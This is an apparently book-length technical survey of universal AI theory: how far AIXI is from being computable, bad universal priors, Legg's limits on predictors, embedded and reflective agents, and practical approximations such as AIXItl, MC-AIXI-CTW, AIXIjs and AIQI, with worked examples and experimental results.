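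### How far AIXI is from being computable

Some incomputable questions are harder than others. The halting problem is limit-computable, because a machine can guess that a program never stops, run it, and change the guess if it stops. The question of whether a program stops on every possible input is one level higher, and no machine's guesses about it are certain to settle on the right answer.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out where AIXI belongs on this scale. They hold that any ideal agent should be limit-computable, because otherwise it could not usefully guide practical research.

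The first result is that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then run this program alongside the agent, giving a reward of 0 until the agent first deviates from the program's prediction and 1 in every cycle after that. This environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some weight, say 1/1,000. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so its expected reward falls towards 0 as the zeros continue. Once it is below 1/1,000, AIXI does better by deviating, because this environment makes a deviation worth at least that much. AIXI therefore deviates from the program that supposedly computes its actions, which is a contradiction.

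Finding AIXI's exact action may be even harder than the halting problem, partly because actions can tie. Suppose a machine estimates the expected rewards of two actions as 0.4998 and 0.4999 after a day of computing, and as 0.49997 and 0.49996 after a month. The actions may be equal, or one may be better by a margin too small to show yet, and the machine may never determine which. An agent that accepts any action within a small error of the best avoids this problem, because it can keep its current choice until another action looks better by a clear margin.

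The other reason is that some environments end, because the program behind them stops printing. Hutter's 2005 definition of AIXI without a fixed lifetime counts rewards only in futures that continue forever. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no more rewards. Under the 2005 definition, the agent takes the tiny reward. The agent also has to know which futures never end, which raises its level of incomputability. Leike and Hutter replace this definition with one that counts every reward the agent receives.

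| Agent | Finding the best action | Finding an action within a chosen error of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Incomputable, at most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI without a fixed lifetime, counting only endless futures | Not limit-computable on some universal machines | Not limit-computable on some universal machines |
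| AIXI without a fixed lifetime, counting every reward | Incomputable, at most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |

Leike and Hutter's abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable, but they prove this only for the version that takes endless futures into account, and only on specially constructed universal machines. Even so, it is too strong to say simply that AIXI is limit-computable. With a fixed lifetime, its expected rewards are limit-computable, but a machine that can only approximate them ever more closely may never settle on one of two actions that are tied.

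The theorems do little damage to AIXI as an ideal. With the corrected definition, a machine can approach an agent that is within any chosen error of the best, and the allowed error can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018), the journal version of this work, also reports such approximations. But the theorem gives no time limit for the approximation, so nobody will know how good the machine's answer is at any given time.

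### A prior that makes AIXI obey

The choice of universal machine is a more serious problem. In the earlier example with three programs, the agent chose action A, worth 0.8, over action B, worth 0.6. The program that rewards A with 1 was 3 bits long, and the one that rewards B with 3 was 5 bits long. If another universal machine swaps these lengths, the program that rewards B has a probability of 0.8, so B is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and A is worth only 0.2. The agent now chooses B, even though the environments and the evidence are the same.

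The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, its number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. The predictions don't affect which data arrive, so the data eventually correct a bad prior. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and a bad prior can discourage it from ever taking the action that would correct the prior.

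Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turn this into a theorem about what they call the dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and the ordinary mixture of environments, ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They call this punishment "hell". The new mixture is

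$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. The mixture ξ′ still gives some weight to every environment in the class, so it is as universal as the original. As long as the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations, and no evidence can change their relative weights. The agent always gives ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε).

In the coin game, for example, suppose π always guesses 1, ε is 0.01, and the coins land heads 80% of the time. From watching the coins, the agent learns that two heads turn up in 64% of tosses and one head in only 32%. But it still assigns a 99% probability to being sent to hell if it guesses 2. Guessing 1 has an expected reward of 0.32 per toss, while switching to 2 has about 0.01 × 0.64, or 0.006, so the agent keeps guessing 1 forever. It would consider other policies only if it expected π to earn less than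 about 0.01.

The same construction works in more serious problems. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that correctly predicts one bit in three. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy predicts worse than a coin toss, and it would keep pulling the same lever on a row of slot machines if that lever sometimes paid out. The construction applies to all Bayesian agents unless the class of environments is much narrower. One exception is a class in which the agent can recover from any mistake, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages.

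Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles and two possible actions. They use a universal machine on which every program begins with *m* extra bits, one for each cycle. If a bit is 1, the two actions are swapped in that cycle. All combinations of extra bits have equal weight, so both actions lead to the same mixture of results. For example, if one lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, half of the weight is on programs that swap them, so both levers have an expected reward of 0.5. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

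### Whether AIXI is still the best agent

Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result does not depend on the choice of machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

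The proof is short. To beat the policy of always guessing 1, a rival policy must at some point act differently after the same history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that guesses 1 and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse in this environment, so it does not do at least as well everywhere. Leike and Hutter call such an environment a "buddy" of the policy it favors. The class contains a buddy for every policy against every rival, and removing all the complicated environments does not change this, because a buddy needs only a finite number of states.

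The other main claim is that AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score. This is true if AIXI and the score use the same universal machine. If they use different machines, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter also keep AIXI fixed and change the score, putting almost all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. With 99.9% of the weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. On a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

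Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since it depends on the choice of universal machine. AIXI still maximises expected reward for whatever weights its designers give it and learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. But it can no longer be called the best agent in a sense that is both informative and independent of the universal machine. Using AIXI as an upper limit on real machines has the same weakness, because one can't say how far a real machine falls short of AIXI without first choosing a universal machine.

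### Looking for a natural machine

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose these machines. The one behind the indifference prior looks contrived, because it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. One might rule out such machines by requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. The indifference prior's machine needs about *m* extra bits to imitate a standard one, so this test would exclude it for an agent with a long lifetime.

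The test works badly against the dogmatic prior. The dogmatic machine can imitate a standard one with about log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) extra bits, which is only 7 bits for ε = 0.01. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the standard one needs a program that describes the standard machine, the policy π and ε, and a policy like "do nothing" adds very little to that program's length. The test also requires someone to choose the standard machine, which raises the original question again. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by considering all universal machines together and weighting them by how easily they imitate one another, but he found that no weights remain stable under this process.

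For pure prediction, a supporter of Solomonoff's method can answer the charge of subjectivity by pointing out that different machines lead to the same predictions after enough data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this answer fails for computable methods, because different computable approximations to Solomonoff's method do not always converge. A supporter must therefore give up either computability or this answer.

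A different remedy for agents is to explore more. AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward, and it bases that expectation on its prior, which may be at fault. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration, and its average shortfall from the best possible reward goes to zero whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit-computable version.

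This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap, where no action could earn more than it already gets. BayesExp must also take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous, so it is a poor model for studying irreversible mistakes. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality for general agents would be.

### Every predictor fails somewhere

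In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proves that no computable method is both nearly as general as AIXI and just as elegant. He considers predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next bit, with unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

For any such predictor, one can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous bits. Suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when they are equal. It starts with 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. The counts are now equal again, so the pattern repeats as 101010 and so on. This sequence is easy to continue, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. A predictor that gives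 probabilities does no better, because the next bit can always be the one it considers less likely.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the problem back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who raised it against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. A universal predictor should be able to learn every computable pattern and be computable itself, but no predictor meets both requirements. Solomonoff's method meets the first because it is not computable, so no program can run it and output the opposite of what it predicts.

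Legg then asks whether a predictor could at least learn all the simple sequences. Let *n* be the greatest complexity, in bits, of the sequences it has to learn. The sequence that defeats a predictor *p* needs only *p* itself and a short routine that flips each guess, so its complexity is at most *K*(*p*) plus a constant. If *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the one that defeats it must have a complexity greater than *n*. It follows that

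$$K(p) > n - c$$

for some constant *c*. A predictor that can learn every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity must itself have a complexity of about a million bits.

Predictors of roughly this size do exist. Legg gives the predictor one number, *h*, which counts how many programs of up to *n* bits print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits until *h* of them have printed far enough to include that bit. It then picks a program whose output agrees with the data and predicts the bit that program printed next. Writing down *h* takes about *n* bits. No general method can calculate *h*, and the predictor can't learn it from the sequence.

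Some very simple predictors can still learn very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros. Legg also describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th bit, from some point onwards, takes fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to compute. It runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps. At the 100th bit, the limit is 2<sup>100</sup> steps, which would take a machine that does 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second about 40,000 years. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore ones that no real computer could generate for long.

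However, the short predictor is even slower than the programs that generate the sequences it learns. If the predictor must also be fast, the problem in Legg's theorem returns, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each guess with almost no extra time. For example, a predictor that needs one second per guess fails on a sequence that a similar computer can produce at about one bit per second. Legg notes that his results also hold for measures of complexity that include time or memory.

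The same limit applies to any small practical theory of everything. Such a theory describes a learner that people can run, and that learner will fail in some environment that the same hardware could produce. Legg's results extend to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict the rewards that follow their actions. A small theory therefore has to leave some environments out, and its author should say which. The omitted environments may not matter, since most computable worlds may have little to do with ours.

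*K*(*p*) measures the program before it has seen any data, so the theorem does not require a good theory to be as complicated as everything the learner ends up knowing. A short learning program can fill a large memory with what it learns, as Legg's short predictor does when it selects a program that fits the sequence. The minimum size applies only to a guarantee that covers every sequence up to a given complexity.

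In his last theorem, Legg shows that in any consistent formal system, above some value of *n*, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first one of this kind and print the predictor it describes. The program would need a fixed number of bits plus those required to write down *n*, about 20 for *n* = 1,000,000. It would therefore be a short description of the predictor, but Legg had already proved that every predictor this powerful has only long descriptions.

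Legg estimates that the limit comes at around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. He concludes that at some point the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental. That favours practical theories, though Legg himself was working on a universal one. Much could still be proved about narrower classes, and Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors.

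### An agent outside its own world

AIXI also receives observations and sends actions as though it were outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to change how they think. A real machine is an embedded agent, meaning that its processor and memory are part of the world. Its own actions, or people's actions, can therefore change the program that chooses its future actions.

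Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, used a simple game to show how this assumption can fail. A robot called Rob has cargo worth $1, and another called Omega has cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if it can see that Rob is committed to the trade, so it reads the first eight slots of Rob's memory and checks that they contain a plain program for dropping the cargo. To get the $100 cargo, Rob has to replace part of its own program before the trade.

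A few lines of fixed code can do this. If Rob runs AIXI*tl*, the version of AIXI with limits on program length and time, it cannot, however large the limits are and however often the game is repeated. This is because AIXI*tl* chooses only what goes into Rob's output slot and runs the same program in every cycle. Soares gives a second game in which Omega refuses to cooperate if Rob's processor heats up. AIXI*tl* cannot avoid heating the processor, because it runs an enormous number of programs before each action.

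Soares accepts that AIXI*tl* would win if it were outside the game and wrote Rob's program, but argues that any agent people build will be inside the world. His games refute the claim that, among embedded agents, AIXI*tl* is at least as good as every other agent with the same limits on length and time. Soares objects that AIXI provides no means of studying an agent that changes itself, but he does not reject it as a model of learning.

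### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

The most direct way to model AIXI as part of its world is to let one program explain both its observations and its actions. AIXI's usual mixture treats the actions as external inputs. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, that applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including the agent's own actions. They say researchers usually assume, without proof, that this agent fails.

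Wyeth and Hutter found one genuine failure, in joint AIXI. In their test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. A person would see the pattern within a few cycles. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never become reliable, because it again and again assigns the correct reward a probability clearly below 1. The ordinary AIXI mixture does not have this problem.

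The failure depends on the worst possible sequence of actions, which no program can produce. Wyeth and Hutter analyze the worst case because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers, so it is difficult to guarantee anything about them. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

They also prove a result in joint AIXI's favour. With a small change to Solomonoff's prior, called normalisation, joint AIXI learns to predict every computable environment that involves no chance, whatever actions are taken. The original prior loses some probability to programs that stop printing. For example, it might give 0.6 to a 1, 0.2 to a 0, and leave 0.2 for no further output. Normalisation rescales the first two figures to add up to 1, giving 0.75 and 0.25. Whether the result extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

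The usual claim that an AIXI inside its world cannot learn is therefore too strong. The new theorems are about what the agent can predict, so they don't affect Soares's games, which depend on what it can change.

### Agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an earlier repair from MIRI called reflective AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random when any fixed answer would be wrong. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

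With a reflective oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. Some of these oracles are limit-computable, so a machine could approach this agent by computing for longer and longer.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work to describe agents that live among other agents. Each agent considers a range of possible universes, which include the agent itself as well as its surroundings, and predicts its own actions along with its observations. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition economists call a "grain of truth", its predictions converge to the truth even while the other agents are still learning. This condition is hard to satisfy because each agent must have a hypothesis about others who have hypotheses about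 it. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to satisfy it for a class that includes all computable universes.

An agent acts differently when it predicts itself. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as separate from the world will defect, because defecting earns more whatever its copy does. An agent that predicts itself treats its choice as evidence about its copy's choice. If *q* is the probability that the two choose alike, cooperating has an expected reward of 3*q* and defecting has *q* + 5(1 − *q*). Cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

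The simplicity prior encourages this reasoning because it gives more weight to universes with similar agents. A universe in which two agents share a program takes fewer bits to describe than one in which each has its own. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They also prove that their agents converge to approximately the best response to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar they are to others.

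Philosophers disagree about whether this cooperation is rational. Evidential decision theory supports it because the theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, and one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues take the evidential view for embedded agents. Anyone who takes the causal view can accept their theorems and still think the cooperation is a mistake. The cooperation also depends on the agent's beliefs, and an agent that overestimates its similarity to a stranger will cooperate and get 0.

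The repaired agents keep some of AIXI's other difficulties. They still assume unlimited computation, and a Solomonoff prior over universes still depends on a choice of universal machine. They can predict their own actions, but Soares's first game requires an agent to choose its own code, which is a different task. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat repeated self-improvement. A real machine might rewrite itself to think faster or use less memory, but an agent with unlimited computation has no need to do either.

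## What happens when a universal agent is cut down until it runs?

To run anything like AIXI, a programmer has to replace the sum over all programs, which it uses to learn, and the search through all possible futures, which it uses to plan. AIXI*tl* replaces both in theory but is still much too slow to run. Later agents are far less general than AIXI*tl*, but they learn small games on ordinary computers.

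### AIXI*tl* and its proofs

Hutter first considered keeping AIXI's formula but including only environment programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps. The resulting agent would still search every future by brute force. In chess, it would be guaranteed to play at least as well as any brute-force minimax player with time limit *t*. Hutter calls this guarantee useless in practice, because a brute-force minimax player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

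AIXI*tl* therefore searches through agents instead of environments. Each candidate is a program of at most *l* bits that can run for at most *t* steps per cycle. It outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate.

A useless program could win every cycle by printing an enormous estimate. To prevent this, AIXI*tl* admits only programs with a mathematical proof that their estimates never exceed their expected reward under the universal prior. The procedure is as follows:

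1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of *l<sub>P</sub>* bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its reward. Keep the programs that have such a proof, unless they are longer than *l* bits.
2. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history so far. If a program has not finished after *t* steps, stop it and set its estimate to 0.
3. Take the action with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 2.

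Suppose three programs give estimates of 5, 7 and 9, but the third has no proof. AIXI*tl* takes the second program's action, or the first's if the second runs out of time.

Hutter proves that no program within the three limits ever gives a higher estimate than the one AIXI*tl* acts on. This result compares provable estimates, not reward earned. A program may choose excellent actions but be unable to justify them, or its estimates may be sound but have only a very long proof. AIXI*tl* may also follow a different program in every cycle. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game midway, which is usually hard, whereas changing players between games does no harm.

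AIXI*tl* is too slow to run in practice. Its *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps per cycle are already far too many, and the preparation takes even longer, because checking all the proofs takes about *l<sub>P</sub>*<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>*l<sub>P</sub>*</sup> steps and a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. For 1,000-bit proofs, checking takes about 10<sup>307</sup> steps, far more than Shannon's 10<sup>120</sup> chess games.

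AIXI*tl* is a short program, since its length grows only with the logarithm of its limits. If some program of *l* bits can match human intelligence and prove its estimates, AIXI*tl* can match human intelligence too, given enough time. Hutter concedes that he may have moved the problem of AI "just to a different level", but he considers it progress to have reduced the problem to a question about computation.

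### Context trees in place of all programs

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) present what they call the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a sum over context trees, which are simple rules for predicting the next bit from the last few.

The computer writes the whole history as a string of bits. To make a prediction, it starts at the top of a tree and looks at the most recent bit. Depending on that bit, it either reaches a leaf or looks at the bit before. For example, one tree has a leaf for histories that end in 1, another for those that end in 10 and a third for those that end in 00. Each leaf stores the number of zeros and ones that have followed its ending. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the computer predicts a 1 with probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three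 ones and one zero give 3.5/5, or 0.7.

The tree that suits the environment isn't known in advance, so the agent averages over all trees up to some maximum depth. As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses get more weight. A tree's description has a 1 for every branching point and a 0 for every leaf above the maximum depth. With a maximum depth of 3, the tree above has the five-bit description 10100, so its weight is 2<sup>−5</sup>, or 1/32.

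There are 26 trees with a depth of at most 3, 677 with a depth of at most 4 and 458,330 with a depth of at most 5. Veness and colleagues used depths of up to 96, for which no computer could list the trees. Context tree weighting, an existing method for compressing and predicting data, computes the exact average without listing them. It stores a number for each context *n*:

$$P_w^{\,n} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{kt}^{\,n} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w^{\,n0}\,P_w^{\,n1}$$

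The first term is the probability of all the bits that have followed context *n*, if the tree stops there and treats them as one group. The second is their probability if the tree splits them into two groups by looking one bit further back. Each option gets half the weight, and the same choice repeats at the next level down. When a new bit arrives, the computer updates only the contexts that match the recent history, so the work per bit grows in proportion to the tree's depth, not the number of possible trees.

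The alternating sequence that the frequency counter in the previous section failed to predict shows how the agent learns. Suppose the maximum depth is 1 and the agent has seen 0101010. The first bit serves only as context. A tree that ignores context uses only the counts of the other six bits, three ones and three zeros, and gives them a probability of 0.0049. A tree that uses the previous bit as context captures the pattern that 1 always follows 0 and 0 always follows 1. It gives the same six bits a probability of 0.098, which is 20 times as high. The agent now gives the second tree a probability of 20/21 and predicts that the next bit is a 1 with a probability of 0.86.

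To adapt the predictor for an agent, Veness and colleagues include the action bits in the history but do not predict them. They also keep a separate set of trees for each bit of the observation and reward.

This gives up most of what made AIXI universal. A short program prints the digits of π, so AIXI would soon predict them, but a context tree would treat them as noise. The agent also can't use anything that happened further back than the tree's maximum depth. In return, the agent can run, and Veness and colleagues prove that its predictions improve with experience. If the environment follows fixed rules that depend only on a limited number of recent cycles, and the trees are deep enough, the average squared error of the predictions after *n* cycles shrinks at a rate of log *n*/*n*. If the agent can also recover from any mistake, they argue that its average reward approaches the best possible,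 though they admit that this argument is not completely rigorous.

### Sampled look-ahead in place of full planning

AIXI's planning is too slow even with a fast model. In one of the test games, the agent has four actions, and each can lead to two results. Looking 12 cycles ahead would mean considering 8<sup>12</sup>, or about 69 billion, futures, so MC-AIXI-CTW samples 500 of them instead.

The agent plans with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in computer Go. Starting from the current history, it picks an action and uses the context trees to generate a plausible observation and reward. It repeats this until it reaches a history it has not yet considered, which it adds to its search tree. From there it picks actions at random until it reaches the planning limit. It then uses the total reward to update the average for each action along the path, and starts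 again. When time runs out, it takes whichever first action has the highest average.

Within the search tree, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the action's average reward so far, scaled by the number of remaining steps *m* and the range of possible rewards from α to β. The second is a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried, where *T* counts visits and *C* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose *C* is 1 and the agent has taken 100 samples. It has tried one action 90 times, with a scaled average of 0.6, and another 10 times, with a scaled average of 0.3. The first scores 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and the second 0.3 + 0.68 = 0.98, so the agent tries the second again. This way, it spends most of its samples on promising actions without giving up on the others too early.

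The agent also updates its context trees along each imagined future, as it would if the events were real, and then reverses the updates. It can therefore account for the benefit of learning from an action, provided the benefit arrives within the planning limit.

A universal agent that is cut down until it runs often no longer explores enough on its own. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration because it plans to the end of its life, but MC-AIXI-CTW plans only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. Veness and colleagues therefore make it take random actions during training. In tic-tac-toe, the probability of a random move starts at 0.9999 and falls so slowly that it is still about 0.61 after 500,000 cycles.

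### How MC-AIXI-CTW did in its test games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine games without telling it the rules. The table shows what it needed, on a workstation of the time, to play eight of them nearly as well as possible. Rewards differ between games, so the scores in the last column cannot be compared between games.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Sampled futures per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per cycle |
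|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

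Some of these games are harder than they look. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. The opponent plays rock a third of the time, so this takes three rounds of scissors on average. Those rounds earn nothing on average, and the paper round is a certain win, so the strategy earns 1/4 per round, exactly what the agent scored.

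In the tiger game, a tiger is behind one door and gold behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly reports where the tiger is 85% of the time. After one report, opening the other door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, it is about 6.7. The agent has to work out that it should listen more than once.

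Veness and colleagues tested how much the planning matters by replacing the tree search with a simpler planner that compares only first actions and continues at random. This made little difference in most games. In the extended tiger game, where the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door, the average fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They suggest that most of the test games depend more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

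Veness and colleagues also compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, which likewise learn a model from the history. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in every game they compared. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not play tic-tac-toe, because it would have had to go through every possible observation in each cycle. U-Tree did well in most games but took up to two days to complete 50,000 cycles. No public version of U-Tree existed, so they wrote their own and tuned it separately for each game.

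The ninth game was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only nearby walls, and food and ghosts in its line of sight, and can smell whether food is close. It has about 10<sup>60</sup> states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view. This may be partly because each cycle of the game takes 26 bits, so a tree with a depth of 96 covers fewer than four cycles.

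These results answer the engineer's question on the AGI mailing list about what anybody could do with AIXI. The theory led to a single program that learned poker, mazes and Pac-Man with only a few settings changed. But the program needed half a million cycles to learn tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moves at random, and its designers say it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. Its success is evidence about how context trees and sampled planning perform in small games, but it provides little evidence about what a closer approximation of AIXI would do.

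One of their ideas for extending it was to let the trees branch on general yes-or-no questions about the history, not just on the latest bits. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) developed this in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. Their agent builds its questions in a formal logic, selects a useful set, and applies context tree weighting to the answers. They tested it on controlling epidemics in large contact networks, where the raw history would be far too long for the original agent. However, a designer has to supply the vocabulary from which the agent builds its questions.

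### Grid worlds for comparing universal agents

Seventeen years after Hutter proposed AIXI, there was still only one substantial set of experiments with it. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) added a second, comparing AIXI with several of its variants. The software, AIXIjs, is written in JavaScript. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes interactive demonstrations intended partly for newcomers to the field.

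The agents move around a square grid with walls and reward dispensers. An agent loses 1 point for stepping onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser gives 100 points with a fixed probability, and otherwise looks the same as an empty tile. The agent senses only which of its four sides have walls, so many places look alike.

Exploration is difficult even in this small world. An agent that stands on a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.5 earns 50 per cycle on average. If another dispenser ten steps away gives a reward with probability 0.9, the agent would lose about 510 in missed rewards and step penalties by walking there. It would recover that loss after 13 cycles at the second dispenser, but it doesn't know that this dispenser exists.

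Aslanides and colleagues describe several responses to this problem:

- BayesExp follows AIXI's plan until it expects to learn enough from exploring, and then explores for a while.
- Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true before picking another.
- The minimum description length agent acts on the simplest hypothesis that is still plausible.
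- Knowledge-seeking agents ignore the reward and try only to learn.

A knowledge-seeking agent can aim for observations that it considers improbable, or for observations that reduce its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. These goals are equivalent in a deterministic world, but not in one with dispensers that give rewards at random. If a dispenser gives a reward half the time, the first kind of agent can keep finding it surprising forever, while the second stops seeking it out once it has learned the probability.

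AIXIjs gives up even more generality than MC-AIXI-CTW, because its agents start with models designed for grids of this kind. In return, it allows a controlled comparison, since the agents all face the same world and share most of their code. Experiments like this can show how changing an agent's definition changes its behaviour, but they can't test whether any of the agents is universal. Aslanides and colleagues stress that they mean the algorithms as models of rational behaviour, not as efficient learners.

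### AIQI predicts reward without modelling the world

AIXI and all the variants so far learn a model of the environment and use it to choose actions. Most practical reinforcement learning is instead "model-free", which means it learns directly which actions lead to high reward. It was an open question whether a universal agent could work this way until Kim and Lee (2026) presented AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) in *A Model-Free Universal AI*.

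AIQI predicts its "return", a sum of its next *H* rewards that counts earlier ones more:

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the weights fall. If γ is 0.5 and the next four rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the return is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.125), or about 0.69. AIQI rounds this down to one of *M* levels. With nine levels, 0.69 becomes 6/9.

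In each cycle, AIQI predicts the return for every available action and takes the action with the highest predicted return. With a small probability τ, it acts at random instead. It never simulates the environment or looks ahead. Its predictor is a mixture of hypotheses that it updates by Bayes' rule, much like AIXI's, but the hypotheses are about returns instead of environments.

The main technical difficulty is that AIQI cannot calculate the return for the current cycle until *H* rewards have arrived, so it can't add a return to every entry in its history. Kim and Lee add one only every *N* cycles, where *N* is at least *H*, so that the previous return is always available before the next prediction. They use *N* separate predictors, each starting at a different cycle, so that there is one for every cycle.

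AIQI's returns depend on its own future actions, which depend on its predictions. It therefore needs a hypothesis that correctly describes an agent like itself. This is the "grain of truth" condition again, and Kim and Lee satisfy it with the same reflective oracles that reflective AIXI uses.

Under this condition, they prove that AIQI's expected return eventually stays within any chosen distance ε of the best possible, in every environment in the class. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this for every ε below 1/4. AIQI can because it never stops taking random actions. As with BayesExp, the guarantee holds even for an agent in a trap, and AIQI's random actions will eventually lead it into a trap if one is within reach.

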